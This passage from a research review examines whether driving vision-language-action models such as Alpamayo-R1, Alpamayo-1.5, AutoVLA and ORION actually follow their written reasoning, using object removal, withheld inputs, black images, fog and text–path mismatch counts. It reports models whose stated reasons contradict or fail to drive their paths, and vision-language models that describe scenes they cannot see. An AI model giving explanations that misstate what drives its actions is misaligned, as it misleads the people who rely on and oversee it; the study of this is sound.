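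The results also depended on the random seed. Across three runs, an object's rank within its scene varied by an average of 4.7 places. With about 15 objects per scene, random rankings would have varied by at least seven places, so the ranks carry some information, but not much. Panda and colleagues think the instability means that the model rarely relies on one object and instead combines several cues, such as a person on the crosswalk and two red lights. That is plausible, but the model's random sampling could also reshuffle the ranks, especially if most objects have little effect. Comparing two runs on the same unedited image would show how much variation comes from sampling alone.

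They also blanked every camera except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so the distances may be different in normal use. They didn't examine the model's reasoning text, so the figures cover both cited and uncited objects.

A test of cited objects therefore needs a comparison, such as the one Roelofs and colleagues made. They deleted the road users that people had marked as influential, then deleted an equal number chosen at random from the rest. Deleting the influential road users changed the size of the models' errors by an average of 0.145 metres, while deleting the random ones changed it by 0.051 metres. The influential road users mattered more, but about a third of the change could have come from deleting any road users.

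Manalu and colleagues include no such comparison. For a driving VLA, it would mean erasing an uncited object of similar size in a similar part of the view, then subtracting the resulting change in path from the change caused by erasing the cited object. If erasing the cited pedestrian moves the path by 1.2 metres and erasing a parked motorcycle of the same size moves it by 0.9 metres, only 0.3 metres can be attributed to the pedestrian specifically.

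The subtraction would also largely cancel the effect of the traces that editing leaves, because an erased motorcycle would leave similar ones. People gave ObjectClear high ratings, but a network may react to flaws that people overlook. ObjectClear also edits each frame separately, so the invented background could change slightly between frames, and the rating questions didn't cover that.

Panda and colleagues have already made most of the images needed for such a test. A researcher could collect the sentence that Alpamayo-R1 writes for each original image, find the object it cites, and compare how much the model's path changes when that object is removed with how much it changes when uncited objects of about the same size are removed. If removing the cited objects had no larger effect, the model's sentences, even if they sounded sensible, would be a poor guide to what changes its path.

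### Exact removal in a simulator

A simulator avoids the editing problem because the experimenter can delete an object instead of painting over it. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this in more than 80,000 scenes from the CARLA simulator, using a driving model called PlanT 2.0. PlanT plans a speed and a path from a map, the speed limit, the planned route and a list of nearby objects with their positions, rather than from camera images. Removing a pedestrian therefore takes only deleting one entry from the list. The input also leaves out the car's recent speeds, which could have reflected braking for the pedestrian.

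Even with exact removal, they had to decide how large a change should count. PlanT's plans shift slightly when the same objects appear in a different order, although the scene is identical. The researchers measured these shifts and found that 99% of them were below 2.0 metres per second in planned speed and 1.5 metres in average distance between paths. They used these figures as a noise floor and defined an object's relevance as:

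*R* = max(change in speed / 2.0, change in path / 1.5)

An object counts as relevant if *R* is above 1. If deleting a car raises the planned speed by 3 metres per second and moves the path by 0.3 metres, *R* is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the car's effect on speed makes it relevant.

The noise floor is surprisingly high for a model with such tidy inputs. The average shifts that Panda and colleagues found for Alpamayo-R1 are all well below 1.5 metres. The two models are too different to compare directly, but interpreting a half-metre shift requires knowing how far the same model's path moves when nothing important has changed.

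Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used these measurements to check how well PlanT's attention weights identify relevant objects. The weights determine how much information from each object goes into PlanT's plan, and researchers often read them as an explanation of its driving. On straight roads with one lane in each direction and one relevant object, the most sensitive method of combining the weights identified that object 98.3% of the time. When two objects were relevant, it identified only about 48% of them, both at junctions and on wider roads.

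False alarms were more common. With a stricter setting, when the method picked out a single object, that object was relevant in only 25% to 28% of cases on straight roads and about half of cases at junctions. The researchers think this is because PlanT tends to attend to the vehicle directly ahead. PlanT learned by imitating an expert program that adjusts its speed to that vehicle.

Some of these false alarms may be objects that did influence PlanT. The researchers judged attention against deletion, which misses overdetermined causes. If two cars are each enough to keep PlanT waiting at a junction, deleting either one alone leaves it waiting, so a method that correctly picked out either car would be marked wrong. But this can't explain why attention missed half of the objects in scenes with two relevant ones, because deletion had shown that each of those objects mattered.

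PlanT doesn't generate reasons, but experimenters could use the same approach on a driving VLA in CARLA by rendering each scene with and without the object. They could also remove a pedestrian from the start of the drive, so that the car never slows down and its history fits the empty road. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with obstacles. Alpamayo-1.5 kept moving on empty routes and stopped when they put a pedestrian or a car in its lane, which suggests that the obstacle caused the stop. Testing the explanation would also require checking whether the model's stated reason cited the obstacle, and whether an uncited object at the roadside had any effect.

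### Two pedestrians who hide each other's effect

Even perfect removal can make a true explanation look false. Suppose two pedestrians are crossing in front of a car that is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a model plans the following distances for the next four seconds:

| Pedestrians in the scene | Planned distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Both | 20 |
| Only the one on the left | 20 |
| Only the one on the right | 20 |
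| Neither | 40 |

A driving model plans to travel 20 metres and writes "slow down for the pedestrian on the left". The planned distance stays at 20 metres when a tester erases only that pedestrian, and also when the tester erases only the one on the right. Erasing both increases it to 40 metres. Removing one pedestrian at a time therefore misses their combined effect.

Lusvarghi and colleagues avoid this by starting from an empty road and adding one object at a time. In the example, adding either pedestrian shortens the plan from 40 metres to 20, so each has an effect of 20 metres. This correctly identifies both as causes, but the two effects add up to 40 metres, twice the real total. Averaging the results of removal and addition gives 10 metres for each pedestrian, which adds up to the correct 20. With two objects, this average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint effect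 among its causes. Calculating it for more objects takes much more computation, because each added object doubles the number of combinations.

Computing time is a concern even for simpler tests, since each additional object tested requires a new plan. Autoware, the driving system that Lusvarghi and colleagues used, takes about 160 milliseconds to make one. They therefore tested objects in 10,000 simulated scenes at one junction and trained a small model to predict the results, which it does in 0.9 milliseconds per object. Its predictions had a typical error of 0.5 metres, on effects that ranged from 0 to 10.4 metres. That is accurate enough to pick out the important vehicles, but the model only covers one junction and one driving system, so it couldn't be used to check another driving model's explanations.

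An empty road can also be a misleading baseline for a model trained on busy ones. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted every road user that people considered irrelevant, the models' errors changed by 0.131 metres, almost as much as when they deleted all the relevant ones. They suggest that scenes with so few road users may have been rare in training, and that some models use other vehicles to work out where the road goes. A driving VLA might likewise plan a strange path on an emptied street, and the effect of every added object would then be measured against that path.

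For testing explanations, it may be better to keep the real scene and remove objects in the order the model cites them. The tester erases the pedestrian on the left and reads the model's new explanation. If the model now cites the pedestrian on the right, the tester erases that one too, and continues until the manoeuvre changes or the model has nothing left to cite. In the example, the plan lengthens to 40 metres after two removals, so the model had cited the real causes one at a time. If the model still brakes when it has nothing left to cite, its explanations have left something out. Each removal adds more invented background, however, so the method would work best in a simulator.

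### Reasons that cannot be erased

Many reasons for a manoeuvre aren't removable objects. Manalu and colleagues erased objects in 45% of the 349 driving events for Alpamayo-1.5, 47% for Alpamayo-R1 and 30% for AutoVLA, assuming each object came from a different scene. The remaining events include some where the edit failed and others where the model cited something like a speed limit, a bend or the absence of any hazard. Li and colleagues had a similar gap. Their dataset labels six causes of stopping or swerving, but they left out red lights and stop signs.

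The effect of erasing a traffic light is hard to interpret. If a model writes that it is moving off because the light has turned green, erasing the light leaves a junction without signals, where a careful driver might slow down for a different reason. Panda and colleagues found that erasing red lights moved the path by 0.76 metres on average and erasing green ones by 0.23 metres. The difference is consistent with a model that responds to the colour, but cars at red lights are usually stopped or slowing, so the scenes also differ in other ways.

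Changing the light from green to red would be a clearer test. STEEX, a method by Jacob and colleagues, lets a user change only one kind of object in an image, such as traffic lights. They used it on a classifier that chooses between stopping and moving forward, but the edited images could also be given to a driving VLA. A tester could similarly change the number on a speed limit sign, and could then also predict how much the speed should change.

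Explanations that cite the shape of the road are harder to test. If a model writes that it is slowing down for a bend, the tester can straighten the road in a simulator, but any competent model would then plan a different path to stay on the road, including one whose stated reason had no effect on its speed. The tester would have to ignore the steering and check only whether the car still slows down.

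## Withholding reasoning, images or vehicle history

An experimenter can remove a whole input, such as all the images or the vehicle history, and measure how much worse a model drives. Song, Huai and colleagues did this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (October 2025) by training a separate model for each combination of inputs, some with written reasoning and some without. Removing the reasoning and the images hardly changed the scores, but removing the vehicle history and navigation data lowered them a lot.

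### The DriveMind data

Song and colleagues built their training set, DriveMind, from nuPlan, a collection of real drives released by the company Motional. It has about 50,000 examples, each with pictures from eight cameras and a block of text. The text gives the car's current velocity, the speed limit, the car's positions and velocities over the past three seconds, and a navigation point further along the route. The model writes its reasoning and then the car's positions for the next three seconds, both as text, so the reasoning can influence the path.

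GPT-4.1 wrote the reference reasoning using the recorded labels for lanes, traffic lights and nearby road users, as well as the path the human driver went on to take. It was told to sound as if it were predicting. So these explanations are rationalisations, like the ones AutoVLA and ORION learned from. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 of them for accuracy, logic and agreement with the path, and rejected only two. That is good evidence that the explanations are plausible, but the reviewers could not check why each driver acted.

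The reasoning lists only road users within 20 metres. A car at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in the three seconds the model plans for, so the right manoeuvre could depend on a pedestrian 25 metres ahead who doesn't appear in the reference text.

### Driving without images

Most of the models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. Song and colleagues tested them on 200 scenarios of each of 14 types, with other road users replaying their recorded movements. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, progress, speed limits, comfort and other measures. These are the results for the three-second horizon:

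| What the model had | Closed-loop score | ADE from the human path (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and all text inputs | 92.38 | 0.33 | 2.15% |
| Images and all text inputs | 92.60 | 0.33 | 2.55% |
| All text inputs only | 92.54 | 0.32 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning and images, no history | 87.93 | 0.78 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning and images, no history or current velocity | 81.32 | 2.04 | 5.27% |
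| Reasoning and images, no history, current velocity or navigation | 79.19 | 2.26 | 6.58% |

The model in the third row, which received no images and produced no reasoning, drove as well as the model that had all the inputs and produced reasoning. LLaVA-1.6, another vision-language model, showed the same pattern, scoring 91.32 with all inputs and reasoning and 92.87 without images or reasoning.

Song and colleagues conclude that the planned path comes mainly from the text inputs, and that the reasoning is an "ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator". They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. Li, Tian and colleagues also report in *Drive-R1* that driving models tend to learn to use the vehicle's history as a shortcut.

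One DriveMind example shows how much a model could predict from the vehicle history alone. The car is following a gentle left-hand curve, and over the past three seconds its sideways velocity has fallen steadily from 1.27 to 0.10 metres per second to the right. If that trend continues for another three seconds, the car ends up 1.5 metres to the left, compared with 1.9 metres for the human driver.

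### What these scores can reveal

This test set could hardly show a benefit from reasoning even if a model used it well. The reasoning mostly describes the images, so if the images add nothing to the score, the reasoning is unlikely to add much. In the scenarios where the car waits for a pedestrian to cross, the model without images scored 95.06 and the full model 95.27. The vehicle history already included the human driver's response to the pedestrian.

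Song and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the high scores reflect a weak evaluation, because vehicle history usually predicts the human driver's path and little changes during a test. They also paired each scene's text inputs with images from an unrelated scene, and the scores stayed high. This result supports their hypothesis better than the table does, because a model that relied on its images, or on reasoning drawn from them, should have driven badly with the wrong ones.

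The drop from 92.38 to 79.19 is weaker evidence than it looks. The images show a single moment, so they don't show the car's speed, and without the navigation point a model can't determine which way to turn. I expect a person would also do badly with only these images. In left-turn scenarios, the open-loop score fell from 86.98 to 36.94 without the text inputs.

The drop in open-loop score was also larger in hard scenarios (47 points) than in simple ones (19 points). Song and colleagues take this to mean that models rely more on shortcuts when driving is difficult. But many of the hard scenarios are turns and lane changes, where any driver needs to know the speed and the route.

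Song and colleagues trained a model with reasoning and images but no text inputs, and didn't train one with images alone. Comparing the two would have been more useful, because reasoning should be most likely to help when the model can't use vehicle history. The nearest substitute is their version of OmniDrive, which learned to answer separate questions about the scene and doesn't write reasoning before its path. Without text inputs, it scored 79.69, slightly above the reasoning model's 79.19. This suggests that reasoning didn't help much even without vehicle history, although the two models also differ in other ways.

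Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models, as these tests do, can't show whether a model's path depends on its text. The models could score the same even if changing the reasoning model's text would make it crash.

In a revised version of their paper, Song and colleagues also swapped the stated decision within a single trained model. It scored 92.39 open-loop and 92.17 closed-loop, very close to the reasoning model's 92.56 and 92.38 in the main experiment. This partly answers the objection, but the open-loop score is too coarse to rule out a modest effect. At three seconds, a prediction counts as a miss only if it strays more than 6 metres from the human path, and a scenario passes on distance as long as the average errors stay below 8 metres. When Manalu and colleagues edited the text within a single model, Alpamayo-1.5, its path moved by up to 0.64 metres on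 average, and a shift of that size would rarely affect the open-loop score. Reporting how far the swap moved each path would show whether it had a modest effect.

### Rewarding better paths

Song and colleagues then tried to strengthen the link with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. Most of the reward was for accurate positions and velocities, and a small part was for formatting the reasoning and the path correctly.

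The reasoning model's closed-loop score fell slightly, from 92.38 to 91.74. A model trained only with reinforcement learning, with no example explanations to imitate, scored 84.51 with the text inputs and 55.44 without them. Song and colleagues describe the result without text inputs as well below the original untrained model. The model did do worse than the untrained one on open-loop score (27.84 against 31.50) and collisions, but its closed-loop score was higher (55.44 against 36.99).

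They regard this as a stress test of their hypothesis, but it isn't very demanding. The reward didn't depend on whether the path followed the reasoning, so a model could earn the full reward by writing any well-formatted explanation and extrapolating the path from the vehicle's history.

They also tried two other training methods. In one, a model first learned to write reasoning, then to plan from its inputs and its own reasoning. It scored 91.45 with the text inputs and 74.62 without them. In the other, they added a reward for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that mattered in a scene. The models learned to mention more than 70% of these, but their paths remained very sensitive to small errors in the car's velocity.

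### A false sideways velocity and a mirrored history

Song and colleagues measured that sensitivity with two probes that change a trained model's text inputs without retraining it. The first adds a sideways velocity equal to a tenth of the car's speed. They reasoned that a planner grounded in the scene should mostly ignore such a small error, while one that extrapolates from its text inputs will swerve.

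The models swerved. The end of the path moved sideways by about 8.71 metres for the reasoning model after reinforcement learning and 7.58 metres for OmniDrive, more than two lane widths. In one example, the car is waiting at a red light with pedestrians around. The model's text still recommends staying put, but its path veers to the side. (A tenth of zero is zero, so either the car was still creeping forward or the researchers used a different offset here.)

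These deviations are too large to be explained by simply extrapolating the added sideways velocity. At 10 metres per second, the probe adds 1 metre per second, which would carry the car 3 metres sideways in three seconds. The car would have to be travelling at 29 metres per second, which is motorway speed, for the added velocity alone to carry it 8.71 metres. The models may have learned to associate sideways velocity with sharp turns. The change is also less minor than it sounds, because it makes the car move at an angle of nearly 6 degrees to the direction it points in, which is unusual outside a tight turn or a skid.

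It's also unclear how sound reasoning would prevent this error. Still images show which way the car is pointing, but they can't show that its reported velocity is false. A model could detect a mismatch between the velocity and the recorded positions, but that would only check the text inputs and would have little to do with understanding the scene.

The second probe mirrors the car's past positions from left to right and leaves its current state unchanged, so a car that drifted in from the left appears to have come from the right. Both models consistently reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre. Song and colleagues read the reasoning model's output and found that the text often still gave reasons for a left turn while the path went right.

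I find these cases the most convincing in the study because they come from one fixed model whose stated decision stayed the same while its path reversed. The history must have affected the path without going through the stated decision. However, Song and colleagues say only that the contradictions happen "often" and don't give a rate.

A strong effect of history doesn't rule out an effect of text. Suppose the history moves the end of a path 6 metres to the left, and the text, which also names the left, moves it another 3 metres that way. The path then ends 9 metres to the left. If the experimenter mirrors only the history, the path ends 3 metres to the right and contradicts the text, even though the text still has half as much influence as the history. To measure the text's share, the experimenter must reverse the text as well and see how much further right the path moves.

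Song and colleagues' own attention measurements leave room for such an influence. They recorded how much attention the reasoning model paid to each part of its input while it was writing the path:

| Source | Shallow layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Vehicle state, history and navigation | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| The model's own reasoning | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |

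They conclude that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected". This fits poorly with the table, in which the reasoning gets 17% to 21% of the attention, and more than the history and navigation data in two of the three layers. In their favour, the reasoning is much longer than the other text inputs, so each of its words gets less attention. More than half of the attention also went to text outside all three categories, which could include the instructions and the part of the path already written.

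These attention figures don't show what the model used. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez deleted the objects that PlanT attended to and found that attention was a poor guide to relevance. The low figure for images fits the other results, but the tests with mismatched images are much better evidence that these models hardly used the images.

### Withholding reasoning in harder scenes

A fairer test of reasoning would use scenes in which the vehicle's history doesn't reveal the answer. In *CORAL*, a Princeton senior thesis, Shi (2026) used a Waymo dataset that focuses on rare, safety-critical situations. Shi trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without reasoning under otherwise identical conditions, then applied reinforcement learning to both versions. The reasoning version learned faster, but the final scores, based on human ratings, were 7.96 with reasoning and 7.97 without.

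This makes it harder to attribute Song and colleagues' result entirely to easy scenes. However, Shi also used this score as the training reward, which may have pushed the two versions towards similar paths. Testing a version without images would show whether scoring well on this test set depends on seeing the road. *NoRD* also reports competitive performance, with a third as many tokens, for a driving VLA trained without any reasoning examples. Both results suggest that a model can drive well without writing reasons, but they don't show whether a model that writes reasons uses them.

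Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, withheld the reasoning from models that had already learned to write it. They built a set of a thousand unusual scenarios, including road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather, because ordinary driving gives a model little to reason about. (They estimate that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes.)

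Researchers either hid the reasoning from the part of the model that generates the path or cut it short. Planning got better in some models and worse in others. They also raised the randomness of the text generation until the reasoning was nonsense, and planning quality changed only slightly.

So the weak effect of reasoning isn't confined to easy roads. But a planning score can stay the same even if the paths change, because some may improve while others get worse. Giving a model nonsense text is also a different test from giving it a false decision, because the model might ignore the nonsense but still follow a clear instruction to turn left.

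### Answers about black images

Song and colleagues' blind model had the vehicle's history to guide it. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested what models say about a driving scene they cannot see. They gave 12 vision-language models the questions from DriveBench, their benchmark of 20,498 question-and-answer pairs, first with normal images and then with completely black ones.

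On questions about planning, GPT-4o scored 75.75 out of 100 with normal images and 73.21 with black ones. GPT-3.5 did the marking, and its instructions rewarded coherent explanations as well as correct answers. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. The table shows the accuracy on questions about how another road user is moving, with three options to choose from:

| | Normal images | Black images |
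|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

This is a better test than nuPlan's driving scores because people got 93.3% right, which shows that the images contain most of the answers. A model that used the images well would have scored higher with them than without them, but GPT-4o did no better.

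Xie and colleagues found that a model can guess an object's movement from the question, because the question specifies which camera shows the object and where it appears in the picture. They also rebalanced the original dataset, because "going straight" was the answer to 78.6% of its questions about the car's own future movement.

The results for the other three of the six models are less alarming. These models did much worse with black images, and two fell below the 33% expected from guessing, perhaps because they sometimes declined to answer. Xie and colleagues also found that most models became less accurate when the question mentioned the problem with the image, partly because they more often replied that they couldn't tell. Some of the invented answers may therefore come from a tendency to answer whatever is asked, which a different prompt could reduce.

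Equal accuracy with normal and black images doesn't prove that GPT-4o ignored the normal ones. It might have answered different questions correctly in each condition. Comparing its answers question by question would show how many changed.

DriveBench shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of what a model saw. If a model can describe a car as "facing left" without having seen it, a similar sentence from a driving VLA isn't evidence that the VLA saw the car, let alone that it steered because of the car. DriveBench scores only the answers, so it can't show whether text affects a path.

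### When fog changes the explanation and the path

*Lost in Fog* used milder disturbances than black images, including noise, fog, darkness and glare. Alpamayo-R1's explanation changed in 5,443 of 15,968 comparisons with the undisturbed images. The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, which gives the ratio of 5.3 mentioned earlier.

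These distances aren't comparable with the displacement errors in other studies. According to the paper's formula, each is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps at all 64 points of a path. If every gap were the same size, the result would be eight times that gap. So 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat anything above 5 metres as unsafe and describe it as enough to cross several lanes, but by their formula 5 metres corresponds to a typical gap of only 0.6 metres.

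The ratio is still striking, but it fits two different accounts of the model. In Priyadershi and Frtunikj's main example, noise changes the explanation from keeping a distance from the car ahead to keeping the lane because nothing needs attention. On the first account, the noise hides the car, the model writes that the road is clear, and that sentence makes it plan a faster path. On the second, the noise removes the car from the model's internal representation of the scene, which changes both the sentence and the path, so the sentence itself could have no effect on the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this second possibility.

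The severity of the disturbance doesn't fully explain the link between changed explanations and changed paths. In light fog, paths moved 13.5 times as far when the explanation changed as when it didn't, and in the heaviest noise they moved 2.7 times as far. But the same fog can hide a crucial car in one scene and nothing important in another, so the lost visual information could still have changed both the explanation and the path.

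A tester could separate the two accounts by giving the model the foggy images together with the sentence it wrote in clear weather. If the path returned to roughly where it was in clear weather, the fog would be changing the path mostly through the text. If the path stayed where it was in fog, the images would be affecting it directly.

Random sampling could also produce part of the link. The researchers reset the random seed before each run, but sentences of different lengths use up different numbers of random draws. If the action head takes its starting noise from the same sequence, changing the sentence's length would change the noise and move the path, whatever the sentence meant. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. In the dark condition, more than half of the paths moved beyond the 5-metre limit, but the average error against the human driver rose by only 0.05 metres, which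 may mean that many of the new paths were also reasonable. Fixing the action head's noise separately, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their simulator tests, would rule out this explanation.

A changed explanation can be a useful warning even if it has no effect on the path. In these tests, such changes flagged 65% of the deviations above the limit, with false alarms in 10% of the other cases. But a car on the road has no clean copy of its foggy images, so a monitor would need another reference for comparison, such as the explanation from a moment earlier.

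Priyadershi and Frtunikj also withheld reasoning by limiting the same trained model to a single token of text. Its average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The error rose in every condition, with the largest increase, 0.91 metres, in lane changes. Unlike the comparisons by Song and colleagues and by Shi, this one suggests that reasoning helps.

The sentence may have helped for a reason other than its meaning, because leaving it out also gives the model an unfamiliar input. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest dummy text of the same length as a better control. Manalu and colleagues tested a very similar "filler" edit, which moved Alpamayo-R1's path much less than deleting the text did. The comparison is indirect because they measured how far the path moved, not how accurate it was, but it suggests that this model depends more on having some text in that position than on the reason itself.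 Chembu and colleagues found even less dependence on the reasoning in two driving VLAs. Withholding it barely changed their paths as long as the images and vehicle history remained.

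## Recorded mismatches between stated intention and manoeuvre

When Song and colleagues mirrored a car's history, their model often generated reasons for turning left while planning a path to the right. Driving models' stated reasons also contradict their planned paths in ordinary runs, where neither the inputs nor the text has been altered. Counting these mismatches is easier than running interventions because it requires only the text, the path and a rule for deciding whether they match, though the rule is hard to define.

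### Left and right

Manalu and colleagues took the unedited outputs from their experiments and kept the scenes in which a model's text committed to going left or right. The language model Qwen had already labelled the direction in each text. The researchers then checked which side each planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Texts naming a side | Paths ending on that side | Distance between the median "left" and "right" endpoints |
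|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) | 0.01 m |

ORION's outputs specified left or right too rarely to give a result. Both Alpamayo models scored at about chance, and Alpamayo-1.5's typical "left" and "right" paths ended within a centimetre of each other.

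Manalu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two cases from Alpamayo-1.5. In the first, erasing the truck switched the sentence from "right" to "left", but the path hardly moved. In the second, where the scene was unedited, the stated intention was to nudge right to clear construction barricades on the left side of the lane. The researchers present this sentence as one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its action.

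AutoVLA's high score may have little to do with its reasoning. The model receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which can shape both its text and its path. Researchers who use nuScenes commonly derive these instructions from where the human driver went next. When they do, the instruction reveals which side the path should end on. The 7-metre gap also suggests that many of AutoVLA's scenes are turns, since a nudge moves a car only a metre or so. Repeating the count with a neutral instruction would show how much of the agreement depends on the instruction.

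### A left nudge on a right-hand bend

The Alpamayo scores may be low partly because of how they are measured. If a car travels at 10 metres per second, a plan for the next 6.4 seconds covers 64 metres of road. On a right-hand bend with a radius of one kilometre, which a driver would barely notice, staying in the lane takes the car 2 metres to the right of its initial heading. If the model's stated intention is "nudge left" and the car moves half a metre left within its lane, its path still ends 1.5 metres to the right. Judging the path by its endpoint would count this as a contradiction, even though the car moved left within its lane as stated.

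Manalu and colleagues do not describe correcting for the curve of the road. The endpoint can also be misleading on a straight road, because a car that nudges left around a parked van may be back in the middle of its lane 6.4 seconds later.

Yu and colleagues found an apparent mismatch in Alpamayo-1.5's outputs that came from the lane bending right. The model's stated plan was to nudge left because a rubbish bin was sticking out into the lane, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, so it did nudge left by 1.5 metres.

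However, bends could explain the whole result only if they determined the side of the endpoint in nearly every scene. If they did so in 80% of scenes, and were unrelated to the stated side, a model that always followed its text would match it in half of those scenes by chance and in all of the other 20%. That would be 60%, or 93 of the 155 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 matched in 71. The model probably does depart from its stated direction fairly often, but the endpoints aren't enough to determine how often.

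Manalu and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. Some of their "mistake" edits changed "left" to "right" and produced a second path on the same stretch of road. Subtracting one path's endpoint from the other's would cancel the effect of the road's bend and show whether the word "left" moves the car left.

### Judging the path against the lane

For a more careful count, Yu and colleagues took the 100 Alpamayo-1.5 texts they had judged reliable, meaning accurate about the scene, safe to follow and coherent, and had annotators compare each one with the model's path. The annotators saw the path from above, along with its coordinates and the camera video. They marked a pair as inconsistent if the path contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or departed from it substantially, for example by only slowing down when the text called for a complete stop.

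They found 26 mismatches in the 100 texts. This is far below the 54% in the left-right comparison, but the two figures cover different things. The 100 texts include easy claims, such as keeping the lane or following the car ahead, and exclude most of the model's lane-change texts, which were often unreliable. One person did most of the labelling. A second annotator independently labelled only ten of the original 150 pairs and agreed on all ten.

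Yu and colleagues then tested how well software could reproduce these labels. Given only the text and the coordinates of the path, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 mismatches but also flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs. When they added the car's position relative to its lane, it found 21 mismatches and raised only four false alarms. Across the four judge models tested, most of the false alarms that lane positions corrected came from pairs in which the two measures of sideways movement differed by at least a metre. Mistaking a bend for a manoeuvre is therefore a common error, and any count based on raw coordinates probably includes many such cases.

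Mismatched paths were also more often unsafe, at seven of 26 (27%) compared with two of the 74 matching paths (3%). In one mismatch, the planned path turned left into the kerb. A monitor could treat mismatches as a warning, but 19 of the 26 were safe, so a car that braked at every mismatch would often brake unnecessarily.

### Agreement about speed

Nguyen and colleagues measured agreement on speed instead of direction, which avoids the problem with bends. Before editing any text, they ran ORION and the two Alpamayo models three times each through simulated scenes. Each scene contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign, and no other traffic. Three language models labelled the action each text recommended, by majority vote. A person labelled 200 of the texts and almost always agreed with the language models.

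A phrase like "maintain speed" is ambiguous, because a car that has almost stopped may need to speed up before it has a speed to maintain. Nguyen and colleagues therefore translated each text into a set of acceptable actions that depends on how fast the car is going:

| The text recommends | At 5 m/s or more | Between 1 and 5 m/s | At 1 m/s or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping speed | Keep speed or speed up | Speed up | Speed up |
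| Speeding up | Speed up or keep speed | Speed up | Speed up |
| Slowing down or stopping | Slow down | Slow down | Slow down or keep speed |

Text that recommends keeping a distance from the car ahead counts as "keep speed" if the time to collision is more than two seconds, and as "slow down" otherwise.

They translated the model's path into actions in a similar way, using the speed that the car's controller aims for next. A change of more than 10% counts as speeding up or slowing down. A smaller change counts as keeping speed and also as speeding up or slowing down, depending on its direction. Near a standstill, the threshold is 0.1 metres per second instead of 10%. The text and the path agree if they share at least one action.

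For example, a car travelling at 8 metres per second might have the text "maintain speed" while its controller's target speed is 7.6. The text counts as either keeping speed or speeding up, and the 5% reduction counts as either keeping speed or slowing down. The two agree because both include keeping speed. If the target were 6 metres per second, they would disagree.

Nguyen and colleagues averaged agreement over distance rather than time. They calculated it within each metre of road and gave every metre equal weight, so a whole wait at a red light counts as one metre. Averaging over outputs would let such waits dominate the result. At ten outputs per second, a ten-second wait produces 100 outputs, while two seconds of normal driving produce 20.

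The table shows agreement when the car was 10 to 20 metres from the feature and when it was closer than 10 metres. The dashes mark cells with too few observations.

| Scene | ORION, 10–20 m | ORION, under 10 m | Alpamayo-R1, 10–20 m | Alpamayo-R1, under 10 m | Alpamayo-1.5, 10–20 m | Alpamayo-1.5, under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 82% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
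| Pedestrian crossing | 94% | 92% | 59% | 40% | 56% | 47% |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92% | 90% | 64% | – | 13% | – |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100% | 98% | 50% | 74% | 82% | 52% |
| Red light | 83% | 77% | 84% | 87% | 67% | 96% |
| Green light | 84% | 88% | 86% | 62% | 55% | 50% |
| Stop sign | 74% | 76% | 92% | 59% | 100% | 95% |

ORION's agreement ranged from 74% to 100% across all scenes and distances. The Alpamayo models did at least as well for a pedestrian standing or walking in the lane. However, Alpamayo-R1's agreement fell to 40% close to a crossing pedestrian, and Alpamayo-1.5's fell to 13% on the approach to a stopped car.

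### Text that lags behind the car

Despite the 13% figure, Alpamayo-1.5 mentioned the stopped car every time at that distance, and in the separate obstacle tests it always stopped for a stationary car when it used its own text. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low Alpamayo figures at close range to early braking. The models are already crawling well before they reach the obstacle, but they keep generating advice to slow down.

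Suppose a car brakes from 8 to 2 metres per second, then creeps towards a stopped car at a steady speed while its text still reads "stop for the stationary car". At that speed the text matches only slowing down, but a steady speed counts as keeping speed or speeding up. The text and the manoeuvre are therefore mismatched for as long as the car creeps forward, though a passenger would probably find nothing wrong with the text.

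The models' behaviour at low speed fits this account. In 2,125 cases between 2 and 4 metres per second, Alpamayo-1.5's text recommended speeding up in 1,204 and slowing down in 921, but its controller's main action was to keep speed in all but one. The main action of Alpamayo-R1's controller was to keep speed in every case. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' text and actions agree at low speed only because of small changes within the 10% limit.

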